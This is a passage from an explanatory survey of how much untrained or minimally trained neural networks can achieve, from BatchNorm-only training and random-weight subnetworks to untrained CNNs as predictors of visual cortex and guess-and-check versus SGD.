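$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Frankle and colleagues froze everything, including the output layer, except $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, this left about 8,300 of 1.7 million parameters trainable. The network scored 69.5%, against 93.3% with full training and 10% by chance. Networks with more random channels did better. An 866-layer network, with 65,000 of its 14 million parameters trainable, reached 82%.

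On ImageNet, ResNet-200 reached 32% top-5 accuracy with the same procedure, which trained at most 0.27% of its parameters. Training the output layer as well brought the best network to 57%. Fully trained ResNets exceed 90%, even with a tenth as many layers.

Frankle and colleagues also trained two randomly chosen filter weights per channel in place of $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and top-5 accuracy never passed 4% on ImageNet. The scale $\gamma$ controls the output of an entire filter, while one filter weight changes only a small part of it. Both act at every position, so weight sharing cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

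In ResNet-110, 27% of the learned scales ended within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% after full training. Setting these near-zero scales to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. Much of the learning therefore consisted of switching off unhelpful random channels.

### Mixing random filters

A network can also learn to combine random filters. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze every spatial filter (one that reads more than one pixel) at its random initial values and trained everything else, including the 1×1 convolutions that mix channels at a single position. Freezing the filters reduced ImageNet accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points in networks with 1×1 convolutions after their spatial filters, and by 35 points in ResNet-18, which lacks them in its main blocks.

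If no nonlinearity comes between the two steps, mixing the outputs of random filters $R_j$ with learned weights $a_{ij}$ is the same as applying a new, mixed filter:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(R_j*X)=\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}R_j\Big)*X.$$

To study this case, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial convolution in a ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, with $E$ times as many random filters followed by a learned 1×1 mixing layer. The table gives the resulting networks' ImageNet accuracies (first guess only). The second column compares the number of learned mixing weights with the number of 3×3 filter weights they replace, for a layer with the same number of input and output channels.

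| Expansion $E$ | Mixing weights ÷ replaced filter weights | Random spatial filters | Trained spatial filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing layer | 0 | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 | 7.1 | 72.46% | 71.94% |
| 128 | 14.2 | 72.31% | – |

At $E=64$ the network with frozen filters is practically as accurate as the original, but the second column suggests that the values of spatial filters may still matter. With $c$ input channels, a 3×3 filter is a list of $9c$ numbers, so once a layer has at least $9c$ random filters, their mixtures include every possible filter. With equal numbers of input and output channels, this happens at $E=9$. Beyond that point the random filters don't restrict which filters the layer can learn, and the mixing weights are an indirect way of storing learned filters.

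Even the training is nearly the same. Put the random filters in the rows of a matrix $R$, the mixing weights in $A$ and the resulting filters in $W=AR$. A gradient step on $A$ then changes the resulting filters by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\,R^{\top}R.$$

When $R$ has many more rows than columns, $R^\top R$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the step is close to an ordinary gradient step on the filters themselves.

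The rows with small $E$ are more informative about random filters. At $E=1$, the mixing layer has a ninth as many weights as the filters it replaces, and its mixtures cover only a ninth of the dimensions of filter space, but the network still recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost by freezing. At $E=8$, with slightly fewer learned weights than in ordinary filters, it recovers 96%. So a network needs far less freedom in its spatial filters than it normally has, if it can learn to combine channels. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

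On CIFAR-10, the frozen network with $E=128$ was slightly more accurate than the original (91.89% against 91.60%, averaged over at least four runs). Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this to the random filters discouraging overfitting.

Larger random filters need more mixing. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with filters up to 9×9, freezing random filters reduced accuracy more when the filters were larger and less when $E$ was higher. Most of the variation in large trained filters was near the centre, while in mixtures of random filters it was spread evenly over the patch. Training therefore helped in part by making the filters more local than the architecture required.

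### Choosing which random weights to keep

One can also delete some of the random weights instead of changing or mixing them. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave every random weight an adjustable score. The network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer and treats the others as zero. Training changes the scores but never the values of the weights, and even the batch-normalisation parameters and the output layer stay as they were at the start.

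Their best ImageNet result came from a Wide ResNet-50, which has more channels than a standard ResNet-50 and 69 million weights. Keeping 20.6 million of those weights gave 73.3% accuracy, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million parameters. Ordinary training of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. On CIFAR-10, selecting weights from a sufficiently wide random network matched the accuracy of training that network.

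These numbers invite the conclusion that the weights do not matter. The method, however, has 69 million learned quantities, one score per weight, and it adjusts them with the same labelled images and much the same gradients as ordinary training. For a weight $w_{uv}$ from unit $u$ to unit $v$, the update is

$$s_{uv}\leftarrow s_{uv}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv},$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of unit $u$, $I_v$ the input to unit $v$ and $\alpha$ the step size. The product $\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}Z_u$ is the gradient that ordinary training would use to change the weight. The score goes up when making the weight larger in its existing direction would reduce the loss.

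A pattern of kept and deleted weights can also store a lot of information. Choosing 30% of 69 million weights can encode about 61 million bits, and the labels of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images take less than 13 million, so the selection could store every label. The network needed this selection, because its outputs became random as the share of weights kept approached 100%.

The 73.3% accuracy also depended on the kind of random weights used. All the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random, so each connection ended up with one of three values: positive, negative or zero. With normally distributed weights, the accuracy was 67.95%. Ramanujan and colleagues provide good evidence that a large network does not need finely adjusted weights. They also argue that a wide enough random network must contain a good subnetwork because it contains so many subnetworks.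 This argument applies to almost any task, so the existence of a good subnetwork implies very little about images, and the information about images is in the choice of subnetwork.

### Searching for the wiring

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, tried to encode the solution entirely in a network's architecture. Their evolutionary search started with sparse networks that had no hidden units, then added units and connections and changed activation functions. They scored each candidate by giving all its connections the same weight and averaging its performance over six weights between −2 and 2. (Weight sharing in a convolution is much less restrictive, because each filter still has many separate weights.) The search favoured networks that performed well and had few connections.

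The main tests were simulated control tasks. In one, the network must swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it. In another, it drives a car around a track. The table gives average rewards, with conventional fixed networks for comparison.

| Task | Wiring | Separate random weights | One random value | Best single value | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
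| Pole | Conventional | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Car | Searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Car | Conventional | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

Wiring can encode useful behaviour. The searched networks worked with a single weight value shared by every connection, while the conventional ones needed all their weights trained. But the searched networks failed when each connection got its own random weight. Gaier and Ha explain that the relative values of the weights, especially their signs, must stay consistent. "Weight agnostic" therefore means only that the networks are insensitive to the shared value. The driving networks also received their input from a separate network already trained to compress the images.

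On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the search found a network that reached about 92% accuracy without any weight training. Chance is 10%, an ordinary linear classifier with trained weights also gets about 92%, and trained CNNs exceed 99%. The search used task performance to decide which connections to keep, just as Ramanujan's method used labels to decide which weights to keep, so both methods learned the structure instead of the weights. In a convolution, by contrast, the designers fix the connections before seeing the training data.

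### Redrawing the weights after training

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, approached the question from the opposite end. They trained a network first and then tested how much of the result they could randomise. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix $C$ of the units' weight vectors, which records how strongly each pair of incoming weights varies together across units. They then discarded the individual weights and drew new ones:

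$$w=C^{1/2}g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent normal random numbers. Ordinary random starting weights correspond to setting $C$ to a multiple of the identity matrix. One complication is that a redrawn layer produces a different set of channels from the original, so the next layer's covariance has to be rotated to match them. Guth and colleagues call the result a rainbow network.

On CIFAR-10, sufficiently wide rainbow networks classified images about as well as the trained networks that supplied their covariances. These covariances had low rank, so most of the learned variation lay in relatively few directions. SGD changed the covariances but largely preserved the normally distributed randomness of the starting weights. In this setting, training mainly determined which combinations of its inputs each layer amplified and which it ignored, and the exact weights of any one unit were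 replaceable.

The networks in this test had fixed wavelet filters, a standard set of wave-like patterns, and learned only how to mix channels. The result therefore fits well with that of Gavrikov and Keuper, but it does not show that one can redraw learned spatial filters equally freely. A learned covariance matrix is also large, with about half a million distinct entries for a unit with 1,000 inputs. But its size does not depend on the number of units, so in a very wide layer it is much smaller than the full set of weights.

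### When training and depth replace each other

Saxe and colleagues proposed testing networks with random weights to find good architectures quickly. In their tests on each dataset, the three architectures that were most accurate with random weights included the one that was best after training. A later experiment shows how this method can fail.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial networks with chicks raised seeing a single object, which rotated through only 60 degrees. The chicks could later recognise it from new viewpoints. For the networks, the researchers simulated the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine. They then trained a linear readout on 11 ranges of viewpoint to distinguish the familiar object from another, and tested it on a twelfth.

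With untrained CNNs, accuracy rose from 60.1% at 10 layers to 76.1% at 34 layers (chance is 50%). The researchers then trained the networks on images from the simulated chambers with SimCLR, which needs no labels and teaches a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image. The 10-layer network gained 28.8 points and reached 88.9%, overtaking the 34-layer network, which gained only 4.2 points and reached about 80.3%.

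Calculated as in the earlier two-by-two table, the interaction between depth and training is $80.3-76.1-88.9+60.1=-24.6$ points, so the two were strong substitutes here. Pandey and colleagues describe the extra layers as additional built-in spatial knowledge. But all these CNNs have locality and weight sharing, so the comparison measures the effect of depth, not of convolution. The task is also narrow, with two objects and a readout trained on labelled examples from most viewpoints. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the random 200-layer network performed poorly despite its depth.

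Training can remove a useful tendency that the architecture provides. People readily see a triangle when only its three corners are visible, an effect psychologists call closure. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested whether an Inception network's internal responses to a complete triangle were closer to its responses to aligned corners than to disordered ones. The untrained network showed a weak effect, and training on photographs made it much stronger. The effect was absent after training on random noise with random labels, and after training on photographs that all had their pixels shuffled in the same way. The network had the same convolutional structure in every case.

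## Predicting the visual cortex with untrained networks

Kim and colleagues compared a network with an effect in human perception, but neuroscientists also compare networks with recordings from the brain. They show the same photographs to a network and to a person or a monkey, and measure how well the network's responses predict the brain's. Trained CNNs have done well at this since the 2010s. The usual explanation is that a network learning to recognise objects develops features like the ones the brain has learned. An untrained CNN that did equally well would undermine this explanation, because its success could only come from the architecture.

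Most of the recordings come from the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas involved in recognising objects. Signals from the eyes first reach the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond mainly to edges and local contrast. They continue through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. Untrained networks predict responses in V1 much better than in IT.

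### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of responses that one layer of a network gives to image $x$, and let $y_v(x)$ be the brain's response at site $v$. The site can be a neuron, an electrode or, in functional MRI (fMRI), a voxel, which is a small block of tissue. One method fits a readout that predicts each site from a weighted sum of the network's responses. Ridge regression, a common choice, picks the weights $w_v$ and the constant $b_v$ that minimise

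$$\sum_i\big(y_v(x_i)-b_v-w_v\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)^2+\alpha\lVert w_v\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalises large weights, which is necessary because a layer often has more responses than the experiment has images. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on images left out of the fitting.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits nothing. For every pair of images, the researcher computes a dissimilarity between the network's responses,

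$$d_{ij}=1-\mathrm{corr}\big(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\big),$$

and another between the brain's responses, using the pattern across all voxels of an area in place of $\phi$. With 720 images, this gives two tables of 258,840 dissimilarities each. The score is the rank correlation between the tables. It is high if the pairs that differ most in the network are also the pairs that differ most in the brain.

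A fitted readout can ignore most of a layer's responses and amplify a few, so a good score means that the relevant information is present somewhere in the layer. RSA compares the responses without reweighting them, so a few large but irrelevant ones can dominate the result. The readout is also trained on brain data, so in studies that fit one, "untrained" means only that the network's own weights are random.

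### Widening an untrained network

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures on fMRI responses to 62 object images. All nine predicted human IT well after training and fitting, which suggests that architecture matters little once a network has learned. But architectures may still differ greatly in how well they predict IT before training. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, had already reported that an untrained CNN could rival trained ones.

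The largest claim for architecture came in November 2025, when Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner published *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* in Nature Machine Intelligence. They built dozens of untrained networks of three kinds (convolutional, fully connected and transformer), varied their width, and measured how well each predicted recordings from monkeys and humans. The networks that predicted the recordings well were convolutional, and from layer to layer they reduced the number of positions and added many more channels. As an illustration, a layer with 20×20 positions and 50 channels has 20,000 responses, and so does one with 5×5 positions and 800 channels. The second contains less information about where things are and more about what kinds of pattern are present.

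Adding units did little for the fully connected networks, the transformers, or the CNNs in which the researchers had disabled particular components. A wider layer gives the readout more responses to use, which could raise any network's score. If that were the whole explanation, all three should have improved.

The mathematics of random networks suggests why they did not. A ridge readout's predictions depend on the network only through the products $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$ between images. With $m$ random units in the last layer, and suitable scaling, each product is an average,

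$$k_m(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(x'),$$

which approaches a fixed value as $m$ grows, with random errors that shrink like $1/\sqrt m$. Widening the layer therefore removes noise from a measure of similarity that the architecture determines. In a wide fully connected network with normally distributed weights, this measure depends only on the two images' overall magnitudes and on the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. As in the Fashion-MNIST example, a fixed reordering of the pixels makes no difference to it, so more width cannot make such a network sensitive to edges or textures. In a CNN the measure depends on how the images' patches compare, so removing noise from it is more useful.

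ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes the best untrained networks as strikingly close to classic pretrained models, and reports that they matched the monkey recordings better than they matched high-level areas of the human ventral stream. "Classic" matters here because older trained networks are a lower bar than the best current ones. In a commentary on the study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) write that structure alone can help to explain the alignment, which is a weaker claim than that training is unnecessary. As with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the comparison with fully connected networks cannot separate the effect of weight sharing from that of locality.

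### What training adds in early and late areas

Farahat (2025), in a doctoral thesis, compared trained and untrained CNNs of varying architectures and found that sufficiently complex random-weight networks predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that networks with standard supervised training predict V1 responses only modestly better than networks with random weights. Hand-designed filters for orientation and spatial frequency predicted the same V1 data substantially better than the learned models did. However, adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, improved the match to both V1 and V2 significantly more than standard training did.

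The benefit of training is clearer across larger regions. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one on three streams of the human visual system. With a linear readout, training roughly doubled the network's correlation with brain responses in all three, from 0.091 to 0.180 in the ventral stream, from 0.096 to 0.179 in the lateral stream, and from 0.120 to 0.232 in the dorsal stream. A second measure, which compares sparse components of the brain's responses with the network, gave the trained network 0.187 in the ventral stream but only 0.047 and 0.058 in the other two, close to the untrained baseline. The apparent benefit of training depended on both the measure and the brain region.

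Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) made the broadest controlled comparison in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained more than 600 networks from scratch, varying architecture, size and amount of data, and tested how well fitted readouts from each network predicted recordings from monkey V1, V2, V4 and IT. ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of CNN, predicted the recordings well even before training. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts started with lower scores and needed more data before they began to improve. With enough data, the architectures converged to similar scores.

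Gokce and Schrimpf attribute the higher scores of untrained ResNets and EfficientNets to their convolutional structure. But ConvNeXts are also CNNs, with small filters shared across positions, and they scored low before training. Locality and weight sharing are therefore not enough to produce a high score at initialisation. The comparison does not isolate the effects of other differences between ConvNeXts and ResNets, including how they normalise their responses and how coarsely their first layer divides the image.

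The content of the training images matters too. Networks trained on handwritten digits hardly improved at predicting the brain, while ImageNet and another broad collection of object photographs produced large gains. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), a study from Meta, varied the model size, amount of training and type of image for DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. It compared the models with fMRI and magnetic recordings of brain activity. All three factors affected the match, separately and in combination, and the largest models trained on the most human-centred photographs matched best. During training, the models came to resemble early sensory areas first, and late and prefrontal areas only after considerably more training. This order fits the results with random weights, since untrained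 CNNs also predict early sensory areas best.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for what trained networks have in common. They measured how similar 22,248 photographs of objects are to one another in each of 162 vision models, reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions, and scored every dimension by how consistently it reappears in the other models. Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, the type of architecture had no statistically significant effect on these scores. Untrained networks scored near the minimum, as did raw pixels and random noise. Models with more of the shared dimensions predicted recordings from monkey IT better (the correlation across models was 0.74). Much of the resemblance between networks and late visual cortex therefore seems to come from something that different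 architectures learn from photographs and lack before training.

### An untrained network ahead at V1

Leutenegger (2026) went further, reporting in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* that training makes a network a worse model of V1. He trained one version of a small CNN with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images of 32×32 pixels and left another with random weights. Using RSA, he compared the first layer's responses with fMRI recordings of three people looking at 720 photographs from the THINGS collection. With the photographs at 224×224 pixels, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022.

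A second set of networks gave nearly the same difference, +0.030, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.042. At 32×32 pixels, the size used in training, the difference was −0.001. So the apparent harm from training appeared only when the images were much larger than the training images. In an object-selective area further along the visual system, the trained network predicted responses better than the untrained one.

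*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reached a similar conclusion a month later. It also used RSA on 720 THINGS images, and reported that a single pass through the training data reduced the match to V1 by 25% to 90%, depending on the learning rule.

Later in 2026, Leutenegger showed in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* that his earlier result came from the way he had normalised the brain data. He repeated the comparison with a ridge readout whose settings he had fixed beforehand, and added the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which eight people viewed photographs of natural scenes. The table gives the untrained network's score at V1 minus the trained network's, so a positive number favours the untrained network.

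| Measurement | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge readout | −0.043 | −0.054 |
| RSA, voxel responses not normalised | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, normalised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| RSA, normalised within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The trained network did better with the readout in all five training runs on THINGS and for all eight people in NSD. These results use responses averaged within each region of a 4×4 grid. With one average over the whole image, the trained network's lead on THINGS was only 0.021, and with an 8×8 grid it was 0.045. Some of what training adds to the first layer is therefore information about where its filters respond, which the original analysis lost by averaging.

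### How the normalisation changed the ranking

Voxels differ in their average response for reasons that may be unrelated to any particular image. If those averages stay in the data, all the brain's response patterns share a profile, and the correlations used in RSA partly reflect that profile. In an invented example with three voxels and two images, the voxels' average responses are 1, 5 and 9. The first image changes them by +1, −2 and +1, and the second by −1, +2 and −1, so the images have opposite effects. The resulting patterns are (2, 3, 10) and (0, 7, 8). Their correlation is 0.68, which gives a dissimilarity of 0.32. After subtracting each voxel's average, the correlation is −1 and the dissimilarity is 2, the maximum.

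With many images, the shared profile also imposes a structure of its own on the table. Let $g_i$ be the correlation between image $i$'s pattern and the shared profile. If the parts of the patterns outside the profile are unrelated, the correlation between patterns $i$ and $j$ is $g_ig_j$. When the profile is strong, both factors are close to 1, and

$$d_{ij}=1-g_ig_j\approx 2-g_i-g_j.$$

The dissimilarity then reflects how strongly each image drives the common profile (its amplitude) and almost nothing else about how the two patterns differ. Leutenegger used this sum to measure the effect. In NSD, its rank correlation with the brain's table was 0.88 for responses he had not normalised and 0.07 for responses normalised within sessions. The equivalent sum for the networks correlated at 0.56 with the untrained network's table and at 0.21 with the trained network's.

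The untrained network therefore scored well because amplitude dominated both its table and the brain's. It was no better than the trained network at predicting which images have a high amplitude in the brain, with a correlation of 0.189 against 0.187. When Leutenegger removed the amplitude structure from both tables, the untrained network's lead of 0.116 in NSD became a deficit of 0.009.

The original analysis normalised the voxels over all twelve sessions of the THINGS experiment, but each person saw all 720 photographs in a single session, so a voxel profile specific to that session remained. Removing it reduced the difference from +0.030 to +0.005. The NSD images were spread over thirty sessions, and the same kind of normalisation left no such profile. The profile does not affect a readout, because the constant $b_v$ absorbs each voxel's average.

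Leutenegger tested this explanation by predicting, before he loaded the unnormalised NSD data, that the untrained network would lead on them, and it did in all eight people. Other results were more mixed. Across 28 distinct combinations of distance measure and normalisation on THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and the trained one in 9, with 14 undecided. On NSD with its standard normalisation, the untrained network was clearly ahead in none and the trained one in 13. With Euclidean distance, which a shared profile cannot affect, the untrained network kept a lead of 0.023 on THINGS, which Leutenegger cannot explain. Of the 88 predictions he wrote down in advance, 24 failed.

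Studies should also specify how they set an untrained network's batch normalisation averages. An experimenter can leave these stored averages at their default values or set them by passing some images through the network without training it. In one person's data, the RSA scores of these two untrained versions differed by 0.047, more than the original gap between untrained and trained, and their readout scores differed by 0.002.

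The correction removes the best evidence that training makes a CNN's early layers less like V1. It also casts doubt on *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, which used very similar images and methods, although Leutenegger did not retest that result in the correction. It does not refute Kazemian and colleagues, who fitted readouts and used far wider networks than Leutenegger's, whose first layer has 32 channels.

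### Predicting a brain and performing a task

Leutenegger also tested a baseline that contains no network. It consists of two maps of each image, one of brightness and one of local contrast, averaged over the same grid as the networks' responses. With the ridge readout at V1, it beat both networks in both datasets:

| Predictor of V1 (4×4 grid) | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
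| Trained network | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |

In the original study's RSA, a single brightness value per image scored 0.054, as much as the untrained network. Such a baseline is unlikely to tell a cat from a dog across different photographs, so a high score at V1 can come from image properties that are almost useless for recognising objects. In the object-selective region of the NSD participants, the baseline did worse than both networks, which makes later areas a better test of features that matter for recognition.

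Success on a task doesn't guarantee a match to the brain either. Leutenegger trained one version of his network with feedback alignment, a learning rule that sends errors backwards through fixed random weights. This version classified 38.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had the lowest V1 score of all, below even the untrained network. The untrained network classified at chance because its final classifier was random too. Mahner and colleagues found no correlation between ImageNet accuracy and their measure of shared dimensions, even though that measure closely tracked how well networks predicted IT.

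The two kinds of score also respond differently to more training. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted curves to their networks' scores as a function of training compute $C$, in rescaled units:

$$S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}.$$

The behavioural score compares a network's pattern of confusions between objects with that of primates. It rises slowly, with each tenfold increase in compute closing about 13% of the remaining gap, but the curve levels off only at a perfect match. The match to neural recordings levels off at 0.48. Networks' behaviour can therefore keep becoming more like that of primates after the networks have stopped improving as models of the recorded neurons.

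*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that match the brain with random weights. The best ones beat pretrained classifiers on both a fitted readout and RSA. As with Gaier and Ha's searched networks, the search learned the structure from data, in this case brain recordings. The architectures selected for late visual areas were also competitive image classifiers, but only after their weights were trained with ordinary supervised learning.

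## Drawing weights at random until they fit the training data

Ordinary training combines an architecture with a method of adjusting the weights, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so its results cannot show which of the two favours solutions that generalise. Guess-and-check finds weights without SGD. It draws a complete set of weights at random and keeps them only if the network classifies every training example correctly. Otherwise it draws a new set, without adjusting the old one. If the networks it keeps are as accurate on new data as networks trained by SGD, then the architecture explains why they generalise, and SGD only finds suitable weights faster.

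Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a random draw of weights computes the function $f$. For a training set $S$, guess-and-check returns $f$ with probability

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}\ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S,\quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. The search takes $1/P(S)$ draws on average. The architecture determines $P(f)$, together with the distribution from which the experimenter draws the weights. The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more room than those that do not.

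### Which functions random weights produce

Ebtekar and colleagues show by a counting argument that a function drawn at random would do no better than chance on new inputs. Drawing weights at random instead makes some functions much more likely than others, because far more weight settings produce them.

An invented example is a network with two inputs, each −1 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. Every unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its two inputs and outputs the sign of the total. Each of the nine parameters is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, which gives $4^9=262{,}144$ settings. There are 16 possible functions from the inputs to the output.

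| Function | How many | Settings for each | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | 48,400 | 18.5% |
| AND, OR and variants (one case differs from the other three) | 8 | 14,560 | 5.6% |
| One input, or its opposite | 4 | 11,216 | 4.3% |
| XOR ("the inputs differ") and its opposite | 2 | 2,000 | 0.8% |

These counts follow from those for a single unit, which has 64 settings. If one of its parameters has size 3 and the others size 1, the large one always determines the sign, and the unit is constant or copies an input (possibly reversed). Each of these six functions has 4 settings. Otherwise the output takes the sign shared by most of the three terms, which gives the eight functions of the AND and OR type, with 5 settings each. No single unit can compute XOR, so the network produces it only when the settings of all three units combine in the right way. The ranking does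 not follow simplicity perfectly, since AND comes slightly ahead of copying one input.

Suppose the training set contains three of the four cases, with output 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when both are −1. Only OR and XOR fit these cases. Guess-and-check returns OR with probability $14{,}560/16{,}560$, or 88%. It is right about the missing case 88% of the time if the true function is OR, but only 12% of the time if it is XOR, which is worse than tossing a coin.

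Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did such a count by sampling. Their network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and it could express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and ranked the resulting functions by frequency. The function at rank $r$ had a probability close to

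$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}.$$

By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be one in $3\times10^{38}$. The estimated range of probabilities, 39 orders of magnitude, is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can cover only about ten of them. The frequent functions all had outputs that a standard compression algorithm could shorten a lot. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on complex target functions, it generalised poorly.

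They also used a theorem that links the success rate of guessing to generalisation. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples, the expected error $\epsilon$ of guess-and-check satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

With 600 examples, two classes and $\delta=0.05$, the error is at most about 12% if one draw in $2^{100}$ fits. If only one in $2^{600}$ fits, as when guessing each label at random, the bound is 51%, which guarantees nothing. With 16 examples, the bound is above 50% even if one draw in a hundred fits, so only an experiment can show how well guess-and-check generalises at that size.

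### Telling a 0 from a 7 with sixteen examples

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* and reported test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They used LeNet, a small CNN with more than 10,000 parameters in their version, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. In a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they pointed out that the same network can fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Their random draws did not produce such bad solutions, and the networks they kept were much better than linear models.

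Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, measured after rescaling the weights. According to the talk, SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most networks found by guessing have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. They used each method to find 2,000 LeNet networks that fit 16 MNIST training images of 0s and 7s, then tested the networks on other images of those digits. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

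The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guessing. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. But SGD follows the slope of the loss. For two classes the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct class's output minus the other's, and the size of its slope is $1/(1+e^{m})$. At $m=1$ the slope is 0.27, and at $m=10$ it is 0.00005. Large starting weights make the gap between the outputs large, so SGD almost stops as soon as it has classified the training images correctly. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared guessing with SGD that stopped early.

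Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified all the training images correctly, but further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. SGD therefore moves from typical weights that fit the training data to a much smaller set that generalise better. The architecture still contributes a lot on this task, since guess-and-check achieves about 33 of the 46 percentage points that SGD with a good initialisation gains over chance. SGD then cuts the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%.

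### How the optimiser depends on the architecture

The gap between 82.8% and 96.3% may reflect an effect of SGD that depends on the architecture. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows how the two combine in polynomial regression. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest coefficients that fit the data, and the scaling of the polynomials determines which functions need only small coefficients.

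A smaller version has two coefficients and one training example. Let $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1 s x$, where $s$ is a fixed scale that belongs to the architecture, and let the example be $f(1)=1$. Gradient descent from zero gives

$$f(x)=\frac{1+s^2x}{1+s^2}.$$

With $s=0.1$ it predicts $f(-1)=0.98$, and the learned function is almost constant. With $s=10$ it predicts $f(-1)=-0.98$, and the learned function is almost $f(x)=x$. Changing the scale reverses the sign of the prediction even though the set of available functions and the optimiser stay the same.

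If guess-and-check draws both coefficients from a standard normal distribution and keeps those that fit, its average prediction is exactly gradient descent's prediction. But individual draws scatter around that average, with a standard deviation at $x=-1$ of 0.2 for $s=0.1$ and 2 for $s=10$. A single random solution is therefore less accurate than gradient descent whenever the average is a good prediction, even though both methods are biased towards the same function. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so this is only one possible reason for part of SGD's advantage over guess-and-check.

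### The dispute over width and depth

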